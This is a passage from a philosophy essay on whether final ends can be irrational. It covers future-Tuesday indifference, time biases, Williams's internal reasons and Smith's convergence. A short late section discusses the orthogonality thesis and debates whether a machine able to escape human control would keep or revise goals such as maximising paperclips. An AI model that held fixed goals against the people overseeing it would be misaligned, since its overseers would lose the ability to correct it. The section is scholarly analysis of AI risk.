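| **Facts about reasons are natural facts** | He has a reason to count, because for him to have one just is for counting to fulfil his desire | He has a reason only if counting has the right natural feature, such as reducing suffering |
| **Facts about reasons are irreducibly normative** | He has a reason to count, because it is a further truth that desires like his give reasons | He has a reason only if it is a further truth that counting is worth wanting |

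Desire-based theorists find it harder to accept that values answer to reasons, if "values" means people's attitudes and not the things they care about. The forester thinks that facts about the wood were reasons to care about it before he cared. A theorist who derives every reason from present desires can't say this about a final end, because the only relevant desire may be the desire for that end. If the grass-counter asks why he should want to count grass for its own sake, the theorist can only answer that he already wants to.

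A theorist who appeals to informed deliberation can say a little more to the grass-counter. She can tell him that he would still want to count after thinking it over calmly with all the facts in view. His end could have failed this test, but it passes. Annabel would also pass if nothing she could learn would make her care about her child.

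## Preferences said to be irrational in themselves

Few people feel certain about the grass-counter, so his case can't settle whether someone coherent and fully informed can still have irrational final ends. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Nearly everyone finds this man's preferences irrational, whatever their theory of reasons.

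### Future-Tuesday indifference

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes Parfit's example of a man who cares equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except those on Tuesdays. During each Tuesday he minds pain in the normal way. But when he plans ahead, he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. He would choose an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday over a sore arm on Wednesday. Parfit calls this indifference "a bare fact", meaning that no further belief or purpose explains it.

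Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, separates two parts of Parfit's charge. The first is that the man cares less about some pains although they are no different in themselves. The second is that he does so because of a property that is "purely positional" and "draws an arbitrary line". The first part isn't enough to show that he is irrational. A mother cares more about her own child's pain than a stranger's, although the two pains may feel exactly alike, and she isn't irrational. The charge therefore depends on the claim that the line is arbitrary.

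Parfit's man also differs from most people in two ways. He treats Tuesdays differently from other days, and future Tuesdays differently from present ones. Podgorski's example, Garfield, differs only in the first way. Garfield strongly wants not to be in pain on Mondays, whether they are past, present or future. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, and he is relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. Because his preferences are consistent and never change, nobody can use him as a money pump. If he is irrational, it must be because of what he prefers.

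### Three ways to imagine the man

Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the man. Her Humean constructivism implies that an ideally coherent eccentric who doesn't care about Tuesday's pain may have no reason to avoid it, so she needs to explain why the man seems plainly irrational. According to Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguishes two versions of him.

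In one version, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges agony for Tuesday to spare himself a slight pain on Wednesday, and when Tuesday comes he tries to cancel the arrangement. This version fits Parfit's description best, but it lets us object to more than the content of his preference. The man would pay on Monday to move the pain to Tuesday, then pay again on Tuesday to move it back. His Monday self also seems to be mistreating his Tuesday self, almost as if they were different people.

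In the other version, his preferences stay the same, so he doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even while he is having it. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that his psychology runs in weekly cycles, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he is as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk who stays calm while hot coals burn him. Indy is so unlike us that it is hard to be confident he is irrational. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, reports that Street gives a similar explanation of our intuitions about future agony in general. On this explanation, we wrongly assume that everyone must have a reason to avoid future agony because nearly all of us want to avoid it.

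Chappell objects that Indy doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. So his preference may depend on what pain is like for him rather than on the day of the week.

Chappell proposes a third version, in which the man's psychology is the same every day and his preference is about Tuesdays as such. If he mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain is as agonising as ever. Chappell then offers a choice between two sessions in an experience machine:

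- On Tuesday, the machine produces intense suffering, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine produces moderate suffering.

A man who is genuinely indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays would choose to suffer on Tuesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday instead, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

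This case makes it much harder to say that the man seems irrational only because we have misunderstood his experience. But Street can still insist that he is coherent and has every reason to choose Tuesday, and Chappell has only the intuition that the choice is irrational to set against this. That intuition may arise because the man, once he is in the machine, will desperately want the suffering to stop. A desire-based theory might be able to count that future desire against his choice.

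### Future agony

Parfit thought that desire-based theories could not do this. His Agony Argument, which Sobel, in *Parfit’s Case against Subjectivism*, examines in detail, runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony.
2. On a desire-based theory, a person's reasons depend on what she wants now, or would want now after informed deliberation.
3. Someone could know that agony is coming and, even after ideal deliberation, have no present desire to avoid it.
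4. So a desire-based theory implies that this person may have no reason to avoid it.
5. So desire-based theories are false.

The agony has to be in the future because Parfit doesn't think that sensations are bad in themselves. Being in agony means having a sensation that one intensely dislikes, and we have no reasons for such dislikes. Someone in agony now therefore wants it to end, and a desire-based theory can count that desire, but someone who will be in agony next year may have no desire today to avoid it.

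Many neo-Humeans are willing to say that a villain may have no reason to be moral. It is much harder to say that someone may have no reason to avoid agony. Sobel accepts that people have a reason to avoid it, but he rejects the second step and adds what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle: if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help herself get it. When the agony comes, she will dislike it so much that she will have a reason to escape it, so she has a reason now to prevent it.

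Parfit denies that dislikes are desires, partly because we can't fulfil a dislike or direct one at the future. Sobel answers that this shows only that dislikes differ from some desires. He thinks the real dispute is about whether reasons ultimately come from our being for or against things, and that disliking a sensation is a way of being against it. Such a dislike is also unusually well informed, since a person in pain knows exactly what her pain is like.

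Sobel denies that the transfer principle rests on a view about what is worth wanting. The principle gives no guidance until a person cares about something, and that person needs no reason to care about one thing rather than another. If Parfit still refused to call the resulting theory subjective, Sobel would keep the theory without that label.

Shemmer, who also thinks that reasons come from desires, doubts that Sobel can justify the principle. Sobel says that following it serves a person's concerns, but he needs to show that her future concerns should count today. Pointing out that she will be the same person doesn't help. Her birthday in ten years will also be hers, but that gives her no reason to celebrate it now. The principle also seems too demanding. Suppose a scholar learns that she will one day lose all her intellectual interests and live only to make money. That life doesn't appeal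 to her now, and it is hard to believe that she must start working towards it.

Shemmer proposes instead that only present desires are sources of reasons, but that people can be justified in adopting firm policies about the future, which work like a constitution that ordinary laws can't override. Future agony would then give some people reasons now, but not necessarily everyone.

Sobel notes that restricting his principle to agony would be enough to answer Parfit, and the restriction would also avoid the problem of the scholar. But we would then want to know why future agony counts today when other future concerns don't. The obvious answer is that agony is especially worth avoiding, which is close to Parfit's own view.

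If some version of the principle is correct, a desire-based theory can criticise Parfit's original man, who will mind his Tuesday agony when it comes, and probably Chappell's version too. But it can't criticise Garfield, because even in the middle of his operation, when he wants it to end, he will be glad that it isn't Monday and would make the same choice again.

### Ordinary biases about time

Most people would find Garfield very strange, but ordinary people also care about when their pains and pleasures happen. Philosophers distinguish two common biases:

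- A person with near bias prefers good experiences to come sooner and bad ones to come later.
- A person with future bias prefers pleasures to be in the future rather than the past, and pains to be in the past rather than the future.

A preference shows one of these biases only if uncertainty doesn't explain it. Someone who chooses dinner tonight over a voucher for next year because the restaurant may close is being careful, so this choice doesn't show a bias.

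In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit imagines Proximus, who often postpones a pain even though he knows this will make it much worse. He is clear-headed and doesn't regret his bias. Parfit thinks the best objection is that a pain is just as painful when it is further in the future. But an egoist, who thinks reason requires each of us to do what is best for himself, can't use this objection, because a pain is also just as painful when someone else feels it. If the egoist may consider who will feel a pain, Proximus can ask why he may not consider when he will feel it.

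Parfit then describes a bias that few people want to criticise. A patient wakes up in hospital, where he has come for a safe but very painful operation. He can't have an anaesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon, and the staff give patients a drug afterwards that makes them forget the pain. His nurse can't remember whether he is the patient who had a ten-hour operation yesterday or the one who will have a one-hour operation later today. In the patient's place, Parfit would much prefer to have had the ten-hour operation, even though his life would then contain nine more hours of pain.

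The result doesn't depend on amnesia. In a second case, the patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and is finished, or he suffered for two hours and has one more hour to come. Parfit thinks most of us would again prefer the first, which means five hours of pain in total instead of three.

One might try to justify future bias by saying that we can't affect the past. Parfit replies that a prisoner may be equally unable to affect the torture his guards have planned for this afternoon, but he won't feel about it as he would if it were already over.

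If the patient's preference is rational, the timing of a pain can matter, and we need to explain why it can't matter in the ways Proximus and Garfield care about. Podgorski considers several attempts to justify the ordinary biases and finds none convincing.

One defence of near bias is that we have weaker psychological connections to our distant future selves. Podgorski replies with the case of Jekyll, who needs a painful operation and must also take a pill that will remove his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation will take one hour if he has it before taking the pill, but two hours under the pill's influence. If weak connections made pain matter much less, he should choose the two-hour operation, but it seems clear that he should choose the shorter one.

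Some philosophers defend future bias by arguing that time really passes, so past and future are not just two directions, like left and right. But most theories of this kind don't make the future more real than the past. According to one, the past exists and the future doesn't, which seems to be a reason to care more about past pain.

### Whether future bias leads to bad choices

Critics have also argued that time biases make people choose badly by their own standards. If this argument succeeded, it would count against the biases without assuming which differences in time are worth caring about.

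A version of the argument works against some kinds of near bias. Suppose a woman always values tomorrow's pleasure at half as much as today's, and the next day's at two-thirds as much as tomorrow's. On Monday she compares 6 units of pleasure on Tuesday with 10 on Wednesday:

Tuesday: 6 × 1/2 = 3

Wednesday: 10 × 1/2 × 2/3 ≈ 3.3

She pays a small fee to get the 10 units on Wednesday instead of the 6 on Tuesday. But on Tuesday, the 6 units are worth 6 to her and the 10 are worth only 5, so she pays another fee to switch back. This wouldn't happen if she discounted the future at a constant rate. The argument therefore limits how her concern for future benefits may decline with delay, but doesn't show that any decline is irrational.

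In 2011, Tom Dougherty found a way for future bias to affect choices, though the bias looks harmless by comparison because nobody can choose to move a pain into the past. Podgorski explains it with a patient called Dolores, who has an even chance of a two-hour operation on Monday or a one-hour operation on Wednesday. Because she is also averse to risk, she will give something up to narrow the gap between the better and worse outcomes.

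Before Monday, someone offers her an unpleasant-tasting pill that would shorten her operation by ten minutes if it is on Monday and lengthen it by ten minutes if it is on Wednesday. She takes it. On Tuesday she can't remember whether she has had the operation, and someone offers her another unpleasant pill. This one would shorten a Wednesday operation by ten minutes, but if she has already had the operation, it would give her ten minutes of equally bad pain on Wednesday. She no longer cares about Monday's pain, so she sees refusing the pill as a gamble on 0 or 70 minutes of pain and taking it as a gamble on 10 or 60. She takes the second pill too.

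| Total minutes of pain | If the operation is on Monday | If the operation is on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| No pills | 120 | 60 |
| First pill only | 110 | 70 |
| Both pills | 120 | 60 |

Dolores swallowed two unpleasant pills for no benefit because she was both future-biased and risk-averse, so a critic still has to show that the future bias is at fault.

Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on risk. He imagines Victoria, who cares as much about one hour of pain or pleasure in the future as about five hours of it in the past. On Friday she has to decide whether to spend an hour on Saturday sunbathing or mowing the lawn. A tidy lawn is worth 15 to her, the discomfort of mowing −10, and the pleasure of sunbathing 10. Mowing scores 5 and sunbathing 10, so she sunbathes. Once the hour is over, she divides the pleasure and the discomfort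 by five, but not the value of the lawn. Mowing would now score 13 and sunbathing 2, so she regrets her choice although she has learned nothing new.

Victoria has also volunteered to clear rubbish from a riverbank, and has decided that five unpleasant hours would count as doing her bit. After five hours, the pain of those hours is past and matters to her only as much as that of one future hour. If she kept discounting past pain like this, she would have to work 25 hours to do her bit.

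This would be absurd, but Victoria can avoid it without giving up her future bias. She can be glad that the five hours are over and still count them in full when deciding whether she has done her share. Her regret about the lawn is harder to explain away, but it is less clearly irrational.

Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan (2015) also appeal to regret. Jack wins a free dinner that he can have on any night this week. If he is future-biased, he will end up wishing he had chosen a later night, unless he chooses the last one. They argue that if he is allowed to act to avoid regret, he could put off the dinner until the last night even if it would be worse then. Podgorski answers that Jack would regret choosing a worse dinner immediately, while both dinners were still in the future. If all the dinners are equally good, choosing the last is not obviously wrong.

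Podgorski also doubts arguments from exploitation more generally. A man who prefers apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday will also pay to swap his fruit and then to swap it back, but a change of taste isn't irrational. Podgorski suggests that time bias may be different because someone with a bias now is committed to endorsing the same bias later, and it may be irrational to endorse attitudes that would together make one exploitable. The suggestion is promising, but it needs an account of endorsement. Podgorski argues that endorsing a future preference can't simply mean wanting to have it or believing it to be rational.

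Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn’t Rationally Evaluable*, argues that future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational. Suppose a magician offers a woman either a wonderful holiday in her past or a merely pleasant one in her future. Phillips's argument is roughly this:

1. We can assess her preference only if she is able to represent both holidays adequately and compare them on that basis.
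2. To compare how pleasant they are, she has to imagine each from the inside, as happening now.
3. For her preference to be future-biased, she has to represent the wonderful holiday as past.
4. She can't coherently represent the same experience as both present and past.
5. So we can't assess her preference as rational or irrational.

It wouldn't help her to imagine remembering the holiday, since she could have had a wonderful holiday and forgotten it. If Phillips is right, we no longer have to explain why future bias is rational when near bias isn't.

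But the woman could imagine what the holiday was like and separately believe that it is over. Parfit's patient does this when he imagines how awful the ten hours must have been while believing that they were yesterday. Similarly, when we dread a pain tomorrow, we imagine it as happening now but know that it isn't. So the argument would also seem to prevent us from assessing many ordinary preferences about the future.

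### What makes a difference arbitrary

Podgorski thinks that, apart from a direct appeal to intuition, the best argument against Garfield is the charge of arbitrariness:

1. A rational person's preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences.
2. The day of the week on which a pain occurs is an arbitrary difference.
3. Garfield's preferences depend on it.
4. So Garfield is irrational.

Following Sullivan, Podgorski calls a difference between two things arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Ordinary tastes aren't based on arbitrary differences in this sense, since someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla usually enjoys it more.

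Neo-Humeans can resist the argument in several ways. If Hume is right that there are no reasons for preferences, then every preference is arbitrary in this sense, and Garfield's is no worse than anyone else's. Others may say that a preference without reasons for or against it is permissible, just as an action is permissible if there are no moral reasons either way. A desire-based theorist can say that Garfield has a reason to prefer pain on Tuesdays, because it would satisfy his desire. Many philosophers find this kind of bootstrapping implausible, but rejecting it requires denying that desires give reasons in this way, so Garfield's case isn't neutral evidence against desire-based theories.

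Michael Smith tried to explain the fault as a kind of incoherence. According to Sobel, Smith argues that someone with future-Tuesday indifference draws an arbitrary distinction, which makes his desires less coherent and unified than they could be. Parfit rejected this explanation. He argued that we can call the preference arbitrary only if we already think that a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to care about it less, while its being milder is. Broome's requirement that people be indifferent between some outcomes depends on the same sort of judgment.

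We may not be able to define "arbitrary" without first deciding which differences matter. Suppose we look for needless exceptions. Parfit's man cares about all future pain except pain on Tuesdays. His concerns would be simpler without that exception, but simpler still if he cared about no future pain at all. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary. If a language had one word for pain on any day but Tuesday, its speakers could say that he cares about all of it equally. We could object that this word groups pains in a silly way, but only by assuming that the day of the week doesn't matter.

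We might instead criticize preferences that rest on distinctions people don't apply consistently. Dougherty reports two criticisms of this kind from David Brink. People who prefer their pain to be in the past may still prefer a small future disgrace to a large past one, and they often aren't future-biased about the pains of other people who are far away. These inconsistencies are puzzling, but someone could reply that pain differs from disgrace, and that her own pain differs from other people's. We would then have to explain why those differences don't justify her preferences.

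A stricter definition would call a distinction arbitrary whenever the person can't give a further reason for it. Parfit's man would then be drawing an arbitrary distinction, but so would the man in Hume's example who exercises for his health and can't say why he hates pain. The same would be true of anyone whose reasons end in a final end.

So when we call a preference arbitrary, we seem to be assuming a view about which differences matter, not giving an independent argument for it. The Tuesday case can still support such a view. Someone who is more certain that Parfit's man is irrational than that all reasons come from desires may reject desire-based theories, as Podgorski takes Parfit to do. But many people are just as certain that the patient should hope to have had ten hours of pain yesterday, and Podgorski finds no good explanation of why that difference in timing matters when the day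 of the week doesn't. This should make us more cautious about how much such intuitions can prove.

The charge of arbitrariness is also hard to extend from Parfit's man to the grass-counter. Parfit's man cares about pain and then ignores some of it, but the grass-counter's devotion needn't involve any such exception. Singling out one thing among equals isn't always a fault, since a mother devotes herself to her own child without thinking that other children are less worth loving. So a critic needs to say more than that he has no reason to count grass rather than gravel. If she means that neither is worth a life's devotion, she no longer needs to call his choice arbitrary, but she has to show that some things are worth caring about regardless of what he wants.

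## Whether a reason must be able to move the agent who has it

Suppose a critic tells the grass-counter that friendship is worth caring about whether or not he wants it. He understands her and thinks it over calmly, but feels no pull towards friendship. She may say that he has a reason to make friends and is ignoring it. Bernard Williams would have disagreed, because he held that a person has a reason to act only if sound reasoning from their present motives could lead them to act on it.

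Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, distinguishes two interpretations of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the claim is false unless the person has some motive that the action would serve, while on the external interpretation, it can be true whatever motives the person has. Williams argues that external claims are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else. If he is right, Parfit's object-given reasons exist only for people who could come to respond to them.

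### Gin, petrol and imagination

Williams starts with a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. If the man mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and his belief explain what he did, and he acted rationally given that belief. But Williams thinks it would be very odd to say that the man had a reason to drink the petrol, since he only thought he had one.

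So Williams thinks that a desire provides no reason if it depends on a false belief, as the man's desire to drink what is in the bottle does. A desire also provides no reason for an action that wouldn't satisfy it, so the man's desire for gin gives him no reason to drink petrol. People can also have reasons they don't know about. If there is gin in the cupboard behind him, the man may have a reason to open the cupboard.

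These corrections resemble Hume's two exceptions, but Williams thinks deliberation can involve much more than correcting beliefs. A person can work out how to fit several aims together by pursuing them in a sensible order, or ask which of two conflicting aims matters more to her. She can specify an end, for example by deciding what would make for an entertaining evening. She can also use her imagination, which Williams thinks can create new desires and destroy old ones.

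Imagination can therefore count against a final end. Suppose a woman has always longed, for its own sake, to live alone on an island. She knows the rainfall figures and the ferry timetable, but she has never pictured a wet afternoon in February with nobody to talk to. When she does, the longing disappears. Williams can say that she had less reason to move there than she thought, although she wasn't wrong about any particular fact. On his view, another woman who pictured the same afternoon and wanted the island more than ever would be making no mistake.

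He also takes a broad view of what people can reason from. A person's "motivational set", as he calls it, contains her desires, loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction. None of these has to be selfish.

Williams's view has the hard consequence that people who don't care about what they need may have no internal reason to pursue it. When a sick man denies any interest in his health, we may still say that he has a reason to take his medicine. Williams thinks we usually say this because we suspect that the man must, at some level, want to get well. But if he really doesn't, and neither better information nor further deliberation would change that, he has no internal reason to take it.

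### Owen Wingrave and the army

Williams illustrates an external claim with Henry James's story "Owen Wingrave". Owen's family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. His relatives might say that there is a reason for him to enlist, and they wouldn't withdraw the claim if they learned that nothing he cares about could lead him to do so.

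Williams asks what such a claim could mean. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for action, then someone could act for that reason, and it would help to explain the action.
2. An external reason holds whatever Owen's motives are, so its existence can't by itself explain why he enlists. Something has to motivate him.
3. A belief could provide the link. Owen might enlist because he has come to believe that his family's tradition is a reason to do so.
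4. But a man who believes this already has a motive to enlist, so an internal claim is now true of him. To find what is special about the external claim, we have to ask how he came to believe it.
5. It isn't enough for his family to win him over with stirring speeches. A defender of external reasons needs Owen to reach the belief, and the motive that comes with it, by deliberating correctly.
6. Deliberation has to start from the motives he already has. If it could take him from those to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, he has no way to reach the new motive by deliberating.
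7. So it is very plausible that all external claims are false.

One might answer that a rational person wants to do whatever there is reason to do, and that this general desire will move Owen once he believes there is a reason to enlist. Williams replies that this only postpones the problem, because we still need to know what Owen believes when he believes that. If he believes that correct deliberation would lead him to enlist, we are back at the sixth step.

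The argument's first step is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons from motivating reasons, which explain why someone did something. It isn't obvious that every normative reason could also be a motivating one. In Mark Schroeder's example, Nate loves successful surprise parties but hates unsuccessful ones, and his friends are waiting in the next room to surprise him. The party seems to be a reason for him to go in, but he could never go in for that reason, because finding out about the party would spoil it.

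This example does not help a critic of the grass-counter, since the party is a reason for Nate only because he loves such parties. In *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, Sobel rejects both Williams's condition about explanation and his conclusion, but adds that a theorist who grounds reasons in an agent's concerns can reject them too.

Williams's choice of Owen as his example also matters. Most readers side with Owen against his family, and a value-based theorist can do so too by denying that a family line of dead soldiers makes the army worth joining. Annabel is a harder case for Williams and other subjectivists. If no amount of reflection would make her care about her child, Williams has to deny that she has any reason to feed the child for his own sake.

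Williams replies that we can still call such people cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, and say that things would be better if they behaved differently. He objects to people who insist on putting this criticism in terms of reasons. He thinks they want to accuse the person they are criticising of irrationality, and that this accusation is "bluff" once they have given up any appeal to that person's own motives.

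But a critic who uses "irrational" as narrowly as Scanlon does can say that Annabel is overlooking a reason she has without calling her irrational. Williams may be right that calling her irrational is a bluff, but that doesn't show that she has no reason.

### Where deliberation has to start

In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), Korsgaard objected to the argument. She separates two doubts about reason, as Russell explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*. Content scepticism is the doubt that reason alone can determine what we should do or choose. Motivational scepticism is the doubt that reason alone can move us to do it. Williams seems to offer a way to defend motivational scepticism without first defending content scepticism. On this view, whatever reason might require of Owen, it could move him only through something he already cares about.

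Korsgaard agrees that reasons must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as they are rational. She points out that rage, grief and illness can stop a person from responding even to a simple reason to take the means to an end. Nora's fear kept her from the dentist, but nobody would conclude that she had no reason to go. So when a supposed reason doesn't move someone, it may not be a reason, or the person may be failing to respond to it.

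Williams could reply that he never claimed otherwise, since he asked what deliberation could lead a person to do, not what she feels like doing now. Korsgaard's main point applies to this reply too. Suppose Kant is right that reason itself requires people to value humanity. Every rational being would then have a capacity to respond to that requirement. This capacity would belong to her motivational set along with her desires and loyalties, and deliberation could start from it. The argument rules this out only if the set contains nothing but ends and desires. Anyone who assumes that has already decided that reason has no requirements of its own, so the argument then depends entirely on content scepticism.

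Williams largely accepted this. He later wrote that he had "no basic disagreement" with Korsgaard's paper on this point, according to Finlay's *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009). His thesis therefore has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, a reason must connect with something in the agent, which might be a bare capacity for reasoning. A Kantian can accept this, as can a critic who thinks reason requires the grass-counter to care about other people. In the stronger form, the reason must connect with something like a desire. The stronger form protects the grass-counter from this criticism, but it needs a separate argument.

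Brad Hooker made a related objection to the sixth step in 1987, which Finlay lists among many charges that Williams begs the question about rationality. Williams assumes that correct deliberation is a procedure for getting from old motives to new ones. But a defender of external reasons can hold that being rational partly consists in caring about certain things, such as one's own future pain. If so, someone who lacks that concern isn't deliberating correctly, however carefully he reasons from his other motives, and he would care if he were fully rational. Williams needs an argument against this possibility.

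Hooker also suggested that Williams's requirement might be weaker than it looks. Perhaps a reason only has to be able to motivate an ideally rational version of the person who has it, even if the actual person now has no disposition to respond to it. Korsgaard thinks Annabel already has the capacity to respond to reasons that concern other people, but on this weaker requirement she could have such reasons without that capacity.

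John McDowell suggested that if someone can't reach a concern by reasoning, acquiring it might take something more like conversion. A man who hears jazz as noise may come to love it after years of listening, though no argument from his earlier tastes would have persuaded him. Even so, he may have been missing something from the beginning.

Williams had already said that practical reasoning shades gradually into inspiration and conversion, and he thought this vagueness was a problem only for people who want to call others irrational. But it is awkward for him too. If conversion counts as deliberation, then Annabel may have an internal reason to feed her child, because a week alone with him might change her. If it doesn't count, we need to know why imagining a life on an island can reveal a person's reasons when living a different life can't.

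Finlay thinks nearly everyone has misread the argument, and offers an interpretation that avoids the charge of begging the question. On this interpretation, Williams starts by analyzing what a reason is. To believe that something is a reason for you to act is to believe that it would explain why you acted if you deliberated soundly. "Soundly" means with full imagination, valid thinking and no false beliefs, and assumes no theory of what an ideal person would care about. The Wingraves' military past is no reason for Owen to enlist because he wouldn't enlist if he deliberated soundly.

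The argument now depends on the analysis of "reason", which looks vulnerable. A neighbour who says that Annabel has a reason to feed her child doesn't seem to be predicting what Annabel would do after careful thought. Williams himself remarks that the Wingraves almost certainly don't mean that rational deliberation would lead Owen to enlist. He uses this against defenders of external reasons, but it is just as awkward for anyone who says that "reason" refers to the results of deliberation. Parfit would say that the neighbour means only that the child's hunger counts in favour of feeding him.

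Later defenders of Williams's conclusion have offered other arguments for it, based on good deliberation, an analogy between reasons for action and reasons for belief, and the way people reason with one another. Brunero, in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, finds none of them sufficient. The last has some appeal, since there is little point in offering someone a reason that could never affect what he does, but a pointless remark can still be true, such as a doctor's warning to a patient who will never listen.

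### Whether reason can move anyone by itself

Russell thinks that Korsgaard hasn't refuted motivational scepticism. She can explain why reasons sometimes fail to move people by pointing to grief or rage, but when a reason does move someone, she says only that the person is rational. Russell compares this to explaining why a damp log didn't catch fire, which doesn't tell us how a flame sets a dry one alight.

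Korsgaard defends the difference by comparing action with belief. Someone who follows a sound argument believes its conclusion, and it would be odd to look for a special psychological mechanism that takes her from the premises to the conclusion. Russell replies that the comparison fails at its most important point, because practical reasons have to set a body in motion and beliefs as such don't. Humeans can say that the motivation comes from a desire the person already had, while Kantians have to name some other source.

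This demand for an explanation is fair, but it can't establish that no explanation exists. Coming to believe something is also a change in the brain, so it needs a causal explanation too, yet few people conclude from the gaps in that explanation that arguments don't persuade us. Finlay quotes R. Jay Wallace's related point that we can't settle in advance what can cause what. Whether reflection can produce a motive that no earlier desire explains is partly a question for psychologists.

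A Humean might say that anyone moved by reflection must already have been disposed to be moved by it. That is true in the weak sense that a log that burns must have been flammable. But if such a disposition satisfies Williams's requirement, the requirement excludes very little. The grass-counter might have an undiscovered disposition to be moved by friendship, and we couldn't rule that out by listing what he wants.

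### Smith's hope of convergence

Michael Smith, who argued that future-Tuesday indifference is a kind of incoherence, accepts that reasons depend on what people would want if they were rational, but denies that they therefore vary from person to person. According to Hills's summary in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* (2008), Smith holds that what a person has reason to do is what a fully rational version of her would want her to do in her actual situation. He mostly follows Williams on what rational deliberation involves, but adds that it includes making one's desires systematically justifiable.

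Suppose a woman wants her brother's employer to treat him fairly and her friend to get a fair trial. She might notice that a general desire for people to be treated fairly would make sense of both. If she adopts it, she will also want fair treatment for strangers, whom she hadn't thought about before. Her desires will then support one another better, much as scattered observations do once a scientist finds a law that covers them. Smith thinks this change makes her more rational.

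He thinks that if everyone completed the process, they would all have the same desires about what to do in any given situation. The grass-counter would then have the same reasons as anyone else in his position. If a fully rational version of him wouldn't want him to spend his life counting, he has no reason to do so, however much he wants to.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith gives two grounds for expecting convergence. First, people who argue about reasons treat each other as disagreeing about one question, rather than as reporting what follows from their separate desires. Second, argument has helped produce wide agreement on matters that once divided people, such as slavery and women's rights.

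The first ground is evidence of what people assume, but the assumption could be false. Smith accepts that, if it is, there are no reasons of the kind they argue about. The second is evidence about human beings, who mostly share a capacity for sympathy and a dislike of pain. People who start with so much in common may well come to agree, but their agreement is weak evidence about a man whose only final end is counting grass.

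Hills disputes an earlier step, arguing that rational deliberation needn't include making our desires systematically justifiable. A woman might love her garden, her football team and an old aunt without having a general desire that explains all three, and it is hard to see why she should look for one. If she found one, such as a desire to look after whatever depends on her, she might even care about her aunt in a worse way.

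Even if rationality required unity, unity wouldn't lead everyone to the same desires. A man who wants two of his colleagues to suffer could make his desires more systematic by wanting everyone to suffer. That general desire would explain his earlier ones, just as the general desire for fairness explained the woman's. He could also make his desires simpler by dropping both grudges, but unity alone doesn't favour that. The grass-counter's desires are already about as unified as a person's can be, since everything else he wants serves the counting.

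Smith can point out that scientists also start from different beliefs and still converge. But scientists share evidence, and even a highly unified theory can predict the wrong result. The comparison holds only if something can correct unified desires in the same way. Facts about what is worth wanting could do so, but then those facts would explain the convergence, and a critic could appeal to them directly. Without such facts, we have no good reason to expect the philanthropist and the man who hates everyone to end up with the same desires.

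### Machines with strange goals

Writers on artificial intelligence have a version of this dispute. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. One of his examples, a machine that counts grains of sand, closely resembles the grass-counter.

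Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for intelligence in that narrow sense. But they think a machine able to escape human control would need general intelligence like ours, which lets us reflect on our goals and revise them. They see no reason why such a machine couldn't do the same.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that reflection needs a standard. A machine that wants only paperclips will ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and will usually keep the one it has. It has to reason from its existing motives, as Owen does. Häggström thinks reflection would reliably lead the machine to morality only if there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels such an agent to act on it.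 He is sceptical but doesn't rule this out, and he admits that his own argument partly assumes that stable final goals are possible.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the thesis doesn't apply to large language models, because they absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge. He adds that an intelligence without such values couldn't tell what was relevant, and would face more possibilities than any computer could search. The first point is weakened by the possibility that a system could learn what people value without coming to value it. The second, if correct, limits which minds anyone could build.

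Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, so it doesn't settle whether a sand-counting machine would be rational. Parfit could agree that such a machine might exist and be brilliant at getting what it wants, yet hold that it has no reason to want to count sand. Street could agree that it might exist but deny that it must be making a mistake. Even if Müller and Cannon are right that it would give up counting, this is only a prediction about its behaviour, and we would still have to ask whether it had good reason to stop.

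## Whether the way a value was acquired can make it irrational

A sand-counting machine would have its goal because somebody built it that way. People mostly get their values from parents, habit and accident, and someone who learns where one of her values came from may want to disown it. Its origin might show that the value is irrational even if she can find nothing else wrong with it.

How someone acquired a terminal value can have little to do with the role it plays now. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, imagines a woman who has so often turned on a tap and enjoyed a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake, not in order to drink. Hume's exception for false beliefs doesn't cover cases like hers, so a critic who objects to the origin of her desire needs another standard.

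### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

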